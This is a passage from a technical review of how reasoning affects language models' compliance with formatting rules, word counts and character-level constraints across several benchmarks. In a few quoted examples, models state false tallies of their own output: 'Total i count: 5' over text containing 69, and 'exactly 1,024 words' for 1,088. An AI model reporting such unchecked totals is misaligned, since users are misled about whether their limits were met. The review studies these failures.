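| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stay close to perfect up to 150 rules or more and then decline steeply, a shape that Jaroslawicz and colleagues call *threshold decay*. GPT-4.1 declines at a fairly steady rate. Claude 3.5 Haiku loses more than half of the words by 100 rules and then levels off near the bottom. These are all 2025 models or older, so the thresholds themselves are out of date, but the shapes show how reasoning might matter more as the rules pile up.

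Reasoning is only part of the explanation. Grok 3, which Jaroslawicz and colleagues did not run in reasoning mode, nearly matches o3 at 500 rules, while DeepSeek-R1 does worse than GPT-4.1 despite its reasoning. Comparisons within a model are more informative. At 250 rules, o3 includes 97.8% of the words at high effort and 91.8% at medium effort. Two Claude models ran both with and without reasoning:

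| Model | 10 rules | 100 rules | 250 rules | 500 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, without reasoning | 100.0 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 44.6 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 92.0 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 52.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 100.0 | 94.4 | 77.2 | 42.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 100.0 | 94.8 | 80.0 | 39.9 |

Reasoning helps Opus 4 by 13.6 points at 250 rules and appears to hurt it at 10 and 100, though the apparent harm probably comes from one bad report at each level. At ten rules, the average and spread exactly match four perfect reports and one with only six of the ten required words. The figures at 100 rules also fit a single very poor report. For Sonnet 4, the differences are small and change direction. With five runs at each level, the Claude results suggest a benefit only for Opus 4 at 250 rules.

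The reasoning models also seem to reason less once the number of rules passes a certain point. With 250 rules, OpenAI's o4-mini took 436 seconds on average to answer and included 86.8% of the required words. With 500 rules, it took only 29 seconds and included 34.4%. Response time is an imperfect measure of reasoning length, but a drop this large suggests that o4-mini wrote a much shorter reasoning trace when the task became harder.

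IFScale is a favourable test for reasoning in some respects. Extra text can't break a rule that only requires a word to appear, so the test can't detect the harm that Senthil Kumar found with precision constraints. The scoring also gives partial credit, so o3 scores 97.8% with 250 required words despite leaving out five or six of them on average, which would fail a strict prompt-level test. Following the rules also made the writing worse. With 500 rules, o3's reports were so short that about every third word had to be a required one, and the reports from o3 and o4-mini became markedly less coherent.

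Success falls much sooner when an answer has to satisfy every rule. If a model meets each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten of ten rules only about 60% of the time. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) attributes the decline to the way these probabilities multiply. Most models in that study could handle only one or two rules with a 90% chance of meeting them all, and the best, GPT-5.5, could handle about six. Reasoning sometimes lowered the measured scores, because models such as DeepSeek used up the output limit on their traces or left out the tags meant to mark the answer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) also treats the decline in success as instructions are added as a well-replicated finding, so the open question is how much reasoning can slow it.

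A newer test, *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that reasoning can slow it considerably. The test has 1,245 tasks in which a user adds one to three checkable constraints over a conversation of four to ten turns. The model writes the final reply, which must satisfy all of them. The constraints come from IFBench and cover 54 types. To ensure every task was possible, Xu and colleagues kept only those that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved within eight attempts.

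Turning reasoning on raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-27B passed from 22.3% to 37.6%. That 15.3-point gain is more than four times the largest that Senthil Kumar measured on IFEval, 3.33 points for Hunyuan-4B. Some of the difference may come from the newer model or the less familiar constraints. But the tasks are also hard because they combine constraints, a difficulty that reasoning might be expected to help with. Most models passed only about a third as often with three constraints as with one, whereas longer conversations made no detectable difference.

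### Individual characters

Rules about commas, capitals and letter frequency depend on single characters, which a model has no direct access to because it processes text as tokens. *SyntaxBench* has six character-level tasks, listed in the table below, and uses both English words and random strings of letters. Larni, Azar and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with zero, one or four worked examples in the prompt, always choosing the most probable next token.

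Qwen3.6-27B provides the clearest comparison between modes. With four worked examples, its percentages of exactly correct answers were:

| Task | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Count the characters in a string | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Say whether a string contains a given letter | 98.1 | 99.0 |
| Pick the longest of several strings | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| Say whether a string is a palindrome | 95.2 | 88.6 |
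| Find the fewest single-character edits between two strings | 32.8 | 29.8 |
| Copy the text between two character positions in a document | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Thinking eliminates the model's few counting errors (eight in 400 questions) and makes little difference to finding a letter. It clearly hurts at recognizing palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. Of the 800 strings, the model judged 55 correctly only with thinking off and two correctly only with thinking on. Nearly all of the added errors were real palindromes that the model rejected.

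Even this result depends on whether the prompt includes a worked example. Thinking raised the palindrome score from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt had no examples, but lowered it from 89.9% to 81.9% when the prompt had one. The condition without examples is closer to IFEval, whose prompts don't include any, and to how most people would ask for a letter without commas.

*SyntaxBench* also reports one model that thinking doesn't affect and another that it helps, but both comparisons are weak. The log shows an average of zero thinking tokens for Gemma4-31B, so its scores may be nearly identical only because it did not reason in either mode. A recording error is also possible, since the log shows zeros for GPT-OSS-20B, which ran only with thinking on. DeepSeek-R1-32B did much better in its thinking configuration, scoring 99.8% on finding the longest string, compared with 43.3% in its "non-thinking"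 one. But the "non-thinking" configuration did not stop the model from reasoning, and the scoring program could not read 37.7% of that configuration's answers across the six tasks.

The hardest task, finding exact character positions in documents of 200 to 500 words, is the closest to checking a finished letter. GPT-OSS-20B got the best result, 6.75% right, with thinking on and four examples. No other model got more than 0.5%. These models can nearly always identify whether a single word contains a particular character, but they can't reliably track character positions over a text as long as the letter to the landlord.

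## Why does reasoning about a rule not guarantee that the answer obeys it?

A model can restate a ban on commas in its reasoning trace and then use a comma in its answer. Researchers have proposed four explanations. Reasoning may make the answer longer, which creates more chances to break the rule. It may draw the model's attention away from the words that state the rule. The model may make a sound plan and then fail to carry it out. Or turning on the thinking mode may change how the model processes the request, before any reasoning starts. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, many of them small, and no single test shows which explanations are correct.

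### Longer answers give more chances to slip

Suppose a model has the same small chance, e, of adding a forbidden comma at every word, and that these errors are independent. An answer of n words then contains no commas with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.001, a 170-word answer passes about 84% of the time and a 237-word answer about 79%. The longer answer passes less often because it has 67 more words where an error could occur, even though the chance of error at each word is the same.

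These lengths are realistic for Qwen3-1.7B, whose answers grew most in Senthil Kumar's test. With thinking on, its median answer had 169 words, and its answers grew by an average of 67 words. For Qwen3-14B, whose answers grew by an average of only 11 words, the same e lowers the pass rate by less than one point.

The formula is only an illustration, because real slips are not independent. A model that has begun a list with commas will probably add more, so slips cluster in some answers. The formula also fits a comma ban better than a rule requiring a fixed closing phrase, which is no harder to follow in a long answer than in a short one.

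Even where the formula fits, the extra length looks too small to explain the whole loss. Across the five Qwen3 models, thinking adds about 29 words to the answer on average. Under the formula, adding 29 words to a 170-word answer can lower the pass rate by at most about six points, whatever the value of e. The pass rate on precision constraints fell by 8.5 points. But answers with precision constraints may have started shorter or grown more than average, so this rough calculation doesn't rule out length as the main cause.

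Senthil Kumar tested the role of length by *length matching*. Each comparison paired one answer from each mode, and only pairs with similar word counts were included. The table shows how thinking changed the pass rate, in points, as the matching became stricter.

| Pairs compared | Share of pairs kept | Planning | Precision | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| Lengths within 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
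| Lengths within 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Lengths within 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 | +1.9 |

Matching on length shrinks the precision loss from 8.5 points to between 1.6 and 2.3, while most of the planning gain remains. Senthil Kumar concludes that length accounts for a substantial share of the loss but not all, and describes the matching as a robustness check, not a causal estimate.

That caution is necessary because reasoning changes the length of the answer. Suppose a user asks for a poem in Italian only, and the model, after reasoning, adds an English translation. The translation makes the answer much longer and also breaks the rule, so the model did not fail because a longer answer gave it more chances to make a mistake. Length matching drops the pair of answers with and without reasoning from the comparison, so the measured loss shrinks just as it would if length had caused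 the failure. The same thing happens when a model leaves out a required copy of the request, which makes the answer shorter, or when the checking program treats a runaway reasoning trace as the answer.

Matching also changes the mix of models. At the 20% threshold, it keeps 49% of the pairs from Qwen3-14B, whose overall score hardly changed with thinking, but only 36% of those from Qwen3-1.7B, whose score fell the most. For these reasons, the drop from 8.5 points to about two probably overstates how much harm extra words alone cause.

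The three matched rows are also weak evidence that length is not the only cause. If it were, the loss should get closer to zero as the matching gets stricter, but it rises from 1.6 to 2.3 points. That rise is small enough to be noise.

Senthil Kumar also grouped the prompts by the length of the answer with thinking off. This avoids the selection problem, because reasoning can't affect the length of an answer written without it. Thinking mostly helped with planning constraints and mostly hurt with precision constraints, whether the answer written without thinking was short or long. The split is therefore not limited to one kind of request, but this grouping doesn't measure how much of the loss comes from added words.

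The length of the reasoning trace seems to matter less than the length of the answer. In Qwen3, longer traces were associated with slightly more success on precision constraints (a correlation of +0.18) and slightly less on planning constraints (−0.10). Li and colleagues likewise found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance.

### Attention moves away from the rule

A language model uses *attention* to draw on earlier text when it computes the next token. Each layer contains several attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. The larger a token's weight, the more it contributes to the head's output. Li and colleagues asked whether the words that state a rule get less weight when the model writes its answer if it has reasoned first.

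They had GPT-4o pick out the words in each request that state its constraints. Let C be the set of those tokens, and let a_j(l, t) be the weight that layer l gives to token j when the model writes token t, averaged over the layer's heads. *Constraint attention* is then

α(l, t) = (1 / |C|) × Σ a_j(l, t), summed over every token j in C.

Li and colleagues calculated the average attention weight on tokens that belong to a rule, then averaged it over all the tokens in the answer. They did this once for the plain prompt and once for the prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The attention drop is the plain figure minus the reasoning figure, so a positive drop means the rule got less weight after reasoning.

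Constraint attention fell in most cases. On average, it fell further where reasoning made compliance worse than where reasoning improved it, especially in the early and middle layers. When reasoning helped, constraint attention often rose during the answer. The published charts cover only two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, both with chain-of-thought prompting.

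Some of the drop may occur because attention weights add up to one, so every token in the trace takes a share that could have gone to the rule. If the request and the answer so far contain 160 tokens, and a head spreads its attention evenly, each token gets 1/160. With a 300-token trace added, each token gets 1/460, about 65% less, even though the head still treats the rule like any other text.

The measure also leaves out any copy of the rule in the trace. A model that has written "no commas" in its trace can attend to those words instead of the original ones. Constraint attention would fall, but the model would still have the information it needs.

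Neither problem directly explains why the drop was larger in the failing cases, but the link between attention and failure is still only a correlation. For example, a confusing request might both scatter the model's attention and make the rule harder to follow.

A better test is to change the attention and see whether compliance changes. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, did this with seven open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Whenever the instructions received less than 10% of the attention, they raised the weights on the instruction tokens towards that level. Loose prompt-level accuracy on IFEval rose for every model, by 5 to 11 points. Llama 3.1 70B went from 45% to 54%.

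So giving a rule more attention can make a model more likely to obey it. But the experiment did not compare answers with and without reasoning, so it doesn't show that reasoning causes failures by taking attention away from the rule. The starting scores were also unusually low. Llama 3.1 70B met 57% of individual constraints before the change, compared with 85.6% in Li and colleagues' plain condition on the same loose measure. Venkateswaran and Contractor had a language model restructure the IFEval prompts to separate each task from its rules, and this may have contributed to the difference.

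Too much attention to an instruction can harm the output, which became incoherent when Venkateswaran and Contractor set an extreme target. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, using a simplified mathematical model in which giving the instruction more influence leaves less for the rest of the text. A moderate boost makes the instruction harder to override, but too large a boost suppresses details that the model needs for a relevant answer.

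Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took problems that a model had already solved, added rules that its correct solution already met, and asked it to solve them again. On mathematics problems, the seven models attended more to the rules in failed attempts than in successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end of the answer. The attention score adjusts for the share of the text that the rules take up, so a longer context does not automatically lower it.

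The two findings are compatible because Qi and colleagues counted wrong solutions as failures, while Li and colleagues counted broken rules. A model may break a rule if it pays too little attention to it, and may get the task wrong if it pays too much. So low attention to the rules isn't a general sign of a bad answer.

### The model does not carry out its plan

If a model broke a rule only because it overlooked the rule, putting the rule into its reasoning trace should fix the problem. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes an experiment that did this. When a prompt asked for an answer without commas, the researchers began the trace with the sentence "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas" and let the model continue from there.

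The added sentence raised the share of IFEval prompts that passed by 5.0 to 6.7 points in three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and by 3.0 points in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen. So some failures seem to happen because the model gives the rule too little weight while it reasons. On a safety benchmark, the researchers also found that the models attended mostly to their own traces during reasoning and rarely to the request. That may be why a reminder in the trace can work better than one in the prompt.

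But even with reminders in both the request and the trace, QwQ-32B still failed about 18% of the prompts, and R1-Qwen-7B, the smallest of the four models, failed about 37%. A model can evidently break a rule that its trace states in plain words.

Senthil Kumar calls this an *execution gap*, meaning that the trace deals with the rule but the answer doesn't follow it. To look for such a gap, he split each Qwen3 trace into overlapping passages and used a small model trained for web search to score how well each passage matched a description of each constraint. The highest score for a constraint was its *trace relevance*. As a check, he compared 50 of these scores with scores for a constraint taken from a different prompt, and the real constraint scored higher 49 times.

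For planning constraints, the correlation between how relevant the reasoning was to the rule and whether the answer passed was only about 0.02, so relevance barely predicts a pass. If discussing a rule helped the model obey it, we would expect more relevant reasoning to go with more passes. The table groups the planning results by outcome.

| Thinking off | Thinking on | Results | Mean trace relevance |
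|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | 73 | 1.28 |
| Pass | Pass | 557 | 0.99 |
| Fail | Fail | 104 | 0.92 |
| Pass | Fail | 39 | 2.82 |

The traces were most relevant in the 39 cases where thinking turned a pass into a fail, so the models don't seem to have failed by overlooking the rule. For neutral constraints, relevance had a weak positive link with success (about 0.15). For precision constraints, the link was slightly negative (about −0.05), but a second measure of relevance, which compared texts differently, gave a positive link of about 0.21. The precision result therefore depends too much on the measure to support a conclusion.

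Trace relevance is also a crude measure of planning. A passage that counts words correctly and one that counts them wrongly can get the same score, because both are about counting words. A model may also generate more text about a difficult rule and still break it. This could hide a real benefit of reasoning about the rule, because the longest passages would occur where failure was already likely.

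In one of Senthil Kumar's examples, a user asks Qwen3-1.7B for two poems about the joy of having dyed hair, with at least 300 words in total. The model correctly calculates in its reasoning trace that each poem needs at least 150 words. It then writes both poems and adds "Word count: 300" at the end, but the checking program counts only 247.

In the second, a user asks Qwen3-4B to write a rubric for evaluating a new employee called Clarissa and to use the letter "i" fewer than six times. The model spends most of its trace spelling out words and counting. It settles on five headings, "Skills", "Behavior", "Work Ethic", "Teamwork" and "Growth", and concludes that they contain the letter five times. The finished rubric ends with the note "Total 'i' count: 5 (under 6)" but contains the letter 69 times.

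Senthil Kumar presents both as execution gaps, but only the poems fit the description well. For the poems, the model had a correct target and missed it. It never drafted them in its trace, so it had no finished text to check or copy and had to estimate the length as it wrote.

With the rubric, the plan was wrong, so even following it perfectly would have broken the rule. The five headings contain only three "i"s, because "Teamwork" and "Growth" have none. In possible text for the body, the model wrongly counted no "i"s in "Reliability" or "Commitment", and it left the body out of its final count. The answer then followed the plan fairly closely, with the same five headings and ordinary sentences beneath them.

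The two failures need different remedies. A model that plans badly needs a better way to count or check, while a model that plans well but then departs from the plan needs help as it writes the answer. In both examples, the model gave the user a false total, so a count at the end of an answer is no evidence that the answer meets the limit.

Other studies suggest that the frequency of each kind of failure depends on the task. Qi and colleagues examined failed mathematics answers from eight models. Models that answered directly tended to make reasoning errors, while those that reasoned first often found the right solution but presented it wrongly, for example by leaving out a unit. This resembles an execution gap. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, however, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) tested newer models on conflicting instructions about form and found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B usually went wrong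 in the trace, by missing the rule that took priority or resolving the conflict incorrectly.

### Does the mode change how the model processes the request?

Before writing anything, a model processes the whole prompt and computes internal values, called *activations*, for every token. If the thinking signal changed these activations, the two modes would differ before the first word of the trace. Senthil Kumar looked for this difference with *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the outcome changes.

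He applied the following steps to each constraint that flipped:

1. Process the prompt in the mode that passed, and store the activations from every layer.
2. Process the prompt in the mode that failed, but replace the output of one component in one layer with the stored version.
3. Let the model write a complete new response, including a trace if thinking is on.
4. Remove the trace and check whether the answer now meets the constraint that it failed before.
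5. Repeat for every layer and component.

For planning constraints, he copied activations from a successful run with thinking on into a failed run with thinking off. For precision constraints, he copied them from a successful run with thinking off into a failed run with thinking on. The sample contained 59 such pairs of runs for planning and 156 for precision, from four Qwen3 models. At least one patch to an attention or feed-forward component (the two main parts of each layer) turned the failure into a pass in 52% of the precision pairs and 31% of the planning pairs.

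The next table gives the average percentage of flips that a single patch restored. A whole-layer patch replaces the combined output of the layer.

| Model | Planning: attention | Planning: feed-forward | Planning: whole layer | Precision: attention | Precision: feed-forward | Precision: whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 31.4 | 31.9 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
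| Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 37.4 | 37.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 43.5 | 43.4 | 44.4 |

Senthil Kumar takes the higher precision rates to mean that the information needed for precision constraints can more often be recovered from how the model processes the prompt. He suggests that planning gains depend more on what the model computes while it writes its trace. The experiment can't test the second idea directly, because the patches affect only the prompt and not what the model computes later, as it writes the trace and the answer.

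Qwen3's template produces the same prompt with thinking on or off, up to the point where the model's reply begins. It then adds an empty reasoning trace only if thinking is off. Because the model has a *causal mask*, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The empty trace comes after the request, so it can't affect how the model processes the request.

The activations for the shared part of the prompt should therefore be the same in both modes. Senthil Kumar's patches cover only this shared part, so each one should replace values with practically identical ones and have no real effect.

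Some other difference between the original and patched runs may have turned the failures into passes. Rounding could be responsible, since the software stores activations at low numerical precision and prompts of different lengths can produce tiny differences. If two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then change too. A difference in the output limit could also explain the result.

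The results are what one would expect if the new run, rather than the content of the patch, restored the flips. The table shows almost the same success rate for every kind of patch, and the gap between precision and planning varied little from early to late layers. When any patch restored a flip, more than three-quarters of the other patches usually did too. Running the failed prompts again without a patch would show how many pass anyway, but Senthil Kumar does not report such a control.

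The higher rate for precision flips could also come from how the model wrote its new response. It wrote a new trace and a new answer for precision flips but only an answer for planning flips, so small differences had more chances to change the text in precision flips. The gap between 52% and 31% is therefore weak evidence that the two types of rule differ.

In Qwen3's template, the thinking signal comes after the request, too late to change how the model processes the request. The two modes therefore almost certainly diverge only afterwards, when non-thinking mode continues from an empty trace and thinking mode starts to write a real one. A model whose template puts the signal before the request could behave differently.

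### How to tell the explanations apart

Length, attention and poor execution can all contribute to the same failure. A model might plan a letter without commas, write more than it would have without reasoning, give the rule less weight as the text grows, and use a comma near the end. Weaker attention could even be why a model fails to carry out a good plan. It is still unknown how much each factor contributes and whether the plan was good to begin with.

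An experiment could separate them by saving the trace from each request and having the model write many answers from it under different conditions. It would need many answers because a single one may pass or fail by luck.

To test whether longer answers explain the loss in compliance, the researcher could count the commas in the first 100 words of each answer, with and without the reasoning trace. If the rates are equal, the extra words explain the loss. If the answers written after reasoning have more commas even in the first 100 words, something other than length contributes to it.

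The researcher could test the role of attention by leaving the trace unchanged and increasing the attention weight on the rule only while the model writes its answer. Another condition could replace the trace with unrelated text of the same length. This text would compete for attention in much the same way but contain no plan, so any difference in compliance would more likely come from the trace's content.

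The last condition would replace the trace with one that ends in a complete draft, after a program has confirmed that the draft obeys the rule. If the model copies the draft and passes, the original plan was probably flawed. If it changes the draft and breaks the rule, the problem is in how it writes the answer.

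## How close do models come to a requested word count, with and without reasoning?

Reasoning often makes a model more likely to write exactly the number of words requested, but it does not reliably reduce the average error. The best reasoning models come very close on short texts but can still miss by hundreds or thousands of words on long ones. Most of the detailed evidence comes from 2025 models, so the scores themselves are out of date.

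### LIFEBench and its score

*LIFEBENCH* (2025), by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, tests only whether models meet length limits. It has 360 tasks in English and Chinese, such as answering an open question, summarizing a long document or expanding a short story. Each task is combined with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of limit (equal to, at most and at least), for a total of 10,800 requests. Lengths for the Chinese tasks are in characters. The researchers ran 26 models and set the reasoning models to medium effort where that setting was available.

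*Length Deviation* (LD) is the size of the miss as a share of the request:

LD = (length of the answer − requested length) / requested length

*Length Score* (LS) turns this into a number between 0 and 100. For an exact length,

LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the answer is too short, and
LS = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) otherwise.

Suppose the landlord letter must be exactly 300 words. A 330-word letter is 10% too long, so LD is 0.1 and the score is 100 × e^(−0.2), or about 82. A 270-word letter is 10% too short, so LD is −0.1 and the score is 100 × e^(−0.5), or about 61. Zhang and colleagues penalize short answers more heavily because a user can delete extra words but has to write missing ones. For a threshold length, any answer that meets the limit scores 100, and one that breaks it loses points at the same rate.

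The Length Score gives credit for near misses, so a model can score fairly well with very few answers of the exact length. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on the exact-length part of LIFEBench. The model's average Length Score was 62.9, but only 4.5% of its answers had exactly the requested length.

### Thresholds are much easier than exact lengths

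Only three of the 26 models score 60 or more on exact lengths, while 19 score above 90 on maximums and six score above 90 on minimums. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scores highest on exact lengths, at 75.4. It scores 99.5 on maximums and 97.0 on minimums.

A high score on maximum word counts is weak evidence that a model can control its length. GPT-4o scores 100 for every maximum from 1,024 words upwards, but when asked for at least 8,192 words, it falls 83% short on average, writing about 1,400 words. A model that rarely writes more than that will almost never exceed a limit of 4,096 words.

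Long minimum word counts are harder to meet by accident. Nearly every model scores above 90 for minimums up to 512 words, but 18 of the 26 models score below 40 when the minimum is 8,192 words, and even o3-mini drops to 76.2.

### Do reasoning models lead?

Reasoning models have the five highest scores on exact lengths, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they are the best at following length instructions. But o3-mini, which scores far above the rest, has no version without reasoning to compare it with, so its lead may come from something else in its training. Some other reasoning models do poorly. For example, o1-mini scores 48.3, below the 51.9 of GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason first.

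The table compares six pairs of models more closely. In each cell, the first figure is for the model without reasoning and the second is for its reasoning counterpart. The deviation is the average size of the miss, whether over or under the requested word count.

| Pair | Exact: score | Exact: deviation | At most: score | At least: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 → 61.3 | 30% → 33% | 96.8 → 96.5 | 90.1 → 93.3 |
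| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 → 57.8 | 19% → 23% | 97.2 → 93.0 | 87.4 → 87.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 52.1 → 57.7 | 22% → 23% | 95.6 → 89.9 | 90.3 → 89.6 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 48.7 → 50.6 | 23% → 29% | 99.9 → 97.8 | 89.3 → 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 → 44.0 | 36% → 53% | 95.2 → 90.2 | 84.7 → 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.3 → 47.7 | 27% → 36% | 96.7 → 93.8 | 79.7 → 74.1 |

On exact lengths, the reasoning version scores higher in four of the six pairs and lower in two, with an average gain of less than half a point. This is weak evidence that reasoning helps in general. The first three pairs are the better test because each compares the same model with thinking on and off. All three scores rise with thinking on, though Qwen3-32B's rises by only 0.2 points. The other three pairs compare separately trained models, and both declines are among them. The reasoning trace itself may therefore raise scores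 somewhat, while the extra training that produces a reasoning model sometimes lowers them.

IFEval's pooled word-count results don't show whether reasoning makes models exceed more maximums. LIFEBench scores maximums separately, and those scores fall with reasoning in all six pairs. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, most of the loss comes from short limits. Its score falls from 80.9 to 70.7 when the limit is 16 words but hardly changes when the limit is above 2,000. There is no matching gain on minimums, where scores rise in three pairs and fall in three. Models already meet nearly all the short minimums without reasoning, so longer answers can't help much there.

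### How the score and the deviation can both rise

The average deviation on exact lengths gets worse in all six pairs, even though four of the scores improve. This is possible because the score can't fall below zero, while an overlong answer can deviate by any amount.

If a model without reasoning wrote ten answers that were each 30% too long, its average deviation would be 30% and its average score would be 55. Suppose that with reasoning, nine answers were exactly the requested length and the tenth was five times that length. The average score would rise to 90, but the average deviation would also rise, to 40%, because the tenth answer is off by 400%.

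The uneven penalty can have the same effect without any extreme answers. An answer that is 20% too short scores 37, and one that is 30% too long scores 55. A model that goes from writing 20% too little to writing 30% too much will therefore score higher, even though it misses the requested length by more.

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at each length suggest that a few extreme answers account for much of the difference.

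| Words requested | Score, thinking off | Score, thinking on | Deviation, thinking off | Deviation, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 91% | 131% |
| 32 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 42% | 51% |
| 64 | 63.6 | 70.6 | 24% | 21% |
| 128 | 74.3 | 77.4 | 18% | 13% |
| 256 | 76.4 | 79.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 512 | 70.6 | 72.4 | 9% | 10% |
| 1,024 | 53.6 | 58.1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2,048 | 43.7 | 53.3 | 21% | 18% |
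| 4,096 | 34.4 | 46.7 | 32% | 26% |
| 8,192 | 25.9 | 36.1 | 42% | 38% |

All of the rise in average deviation with thinking comes from the two shortest lengths. Over the other eight, the average falls from about 21% to 19%. At 16 words, a deviation of 131% is an average miss of 21 words, which a few answers several hundred words long could produce. Thinking therefore seems to improve this model's length control at most lengths, even though its overall average deviation rises.

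Its gains are also largest from 2,048 words upwards, where its scores are low in both modes.

### Exact hits

Xie and Lee measured the *exact-match rate*, the share of answers whose length equals the requested length. They asked for passages of exactly N words on any topic, with N between 1 and 1,000, using a plain request with no advice on how to count. They also tested a prompt that makes the model write a visible countdown.

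| Model | Exact-match rate | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 41.6% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 147% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 14.1% | 139% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.6% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 5.6% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 0.6% | 108% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 1.8% | 1,606% |

Without reasoning, these models almost never hit the requested word count. Reasoning raises Qwen3-32B's success rate roughly ninefold, but only to about 6%. Its average deviation from the requested count also increases, as in LIFEBench.

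o4-mini is in a different class. If Xie and Lee spread their requests evenly between 1 and 1,000 words, a model that got every length up to 400 right and all the others wrong would have a rate of 40%. o4-mini's 41.6% therefore has to include some hits on texts of more than 400 words. Its average miss was 34 words. One listed model appears to do even better, GPT-4.1-nano with 46.0%, but its figures are identical for the plain request and the countdown prompt, which suggests a copying error. On a second test, its rate was 2.3%.

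With thinking on, Qwen3-4B missed the requested word count by an average of 6,654 words, compared with 729 words with thinking off. No request was for more than 1,000 words, so most of the larger average probably has little to do with ordinary counting errors. The small model may have looped until it reached its output limit, or the program that counted the words may have included an unfinished reasoning trace as part of the answer.

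Reasoning doesn't always produce more exact hits either. In their second test, Xie and Lee used 175 ordinary chatbot requests, each with a real question to answer in an exact number of words. o4-mini again did best, hitting the exact count in 46.9% of its answers, but DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 4.0%, compared with 8.6% for DeepSeek-V3. R1's average miss was 45 words, three times V3's. Hitting an exact length may be harder for R1 when it must also answer a question than when it can write about anything, though 175 requests are too few to be sure.

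### Draft, count and revise

Reasoning could help a model meet a word count because the model can write a draft in its trace and count the words. Users can read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace, so Zhang and colleagues examined how the model expanded a short story about a trip to the beach to 16, 1,024 and 8,192 words.

For the 16-word version, the model writes a sentence and numbers each word. The first draft has 16 words, but the model writes another to improve on it. The second also seems to have 16, until the model corrects its count, which included the final full stop. It replaces a word, counts again and gets 15. It revises the sentence once more, counts 16 and copies it into the answer, which does have 16 words.

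At 1,024 words the procedure changes. The model writes a complete draft, describes it as too long, and counts it sentence by sentence, putting a total after each sentence without numbering the words. Many of these totals are wrong. The model gives ten words for the opening sentence, "It looked like the perfect day for the beach", which has nine. The first four passages on its list contain 67 words, but its totals for them add up to 63. After adding what it counts as 108 words, the model recounts everything. It repeats the same totals for those four passages, three of them wrong, and writes that the story has exactly 1,024 words, but the answer has 1,088.

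For the 8,192-word version, the model hardly counts words. It divides the story into nine sections and gives each a word budget, such as 1,000 for the introduction and 400 for the conclusion, for a total of 8,200. It then drafts the story and writes "approximately 8200 words" at the end, although the draft's passages total about 8,600. The answer has 8,961 words.

| Words requested | Words in the trace | Words in the answer | Miss |
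|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 466 | 16 | none |
| 1,024 | 5,910 | 1,088 | 6% too long |
| 8,192 | 9,624 | 8,961 | 9% too long |

The model writes 29 words of reasoning per requested word in the shortest case, about six in the middle case and barely more than one in the longest. Numbering every word of an 8,192-word draft even once would take a far longer reasoning trace than the model wrote, and each revision would need another full count.

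Errors also build up over a long count. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count items scattered through a passage, puts the chance of a correct count at roughly (1 − γ)^N, where N is the number of steps and γ is the chance of an error at each step. If γ is 1%, a 16-step count is right about 85% of the time, and a 1,024-step count almost never is. The study also allows γ to vary with the length of the text. In one of its comparisons, thinking raised accuracy from 40% to 100% on passages of 1,000 tokens, but only from 3% to 33% on passages of 20,000. Counting items in a passage is a different task from writing to length, but the counting step in the loop has the same weakness.

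Even a correct count applies only to the draft. A model can easily copy a 16-word sentence into its answer, but it may change a long text. In the longest example, a character called Maya in the draft is called Ava in the answer. That change doesn't affect the length, but others could add or remove words.

The budgets might explain why thinking helps Claude most on long texts, where its counting is worst. A plan with nine sections can keep a model from stopping after 3,000 words, even if it can't bring the total to exactly 8,192. The gain would then come from planning rather than counting. The three examples show how the loop can work, but they can't establish this explanation or show how often the loop succeeds, since there is only one at each length and all three are better than Claude's average. The answer of 1,088 words has a Length Score of 88, while Claude with thinking on averages 58.1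 at that length.

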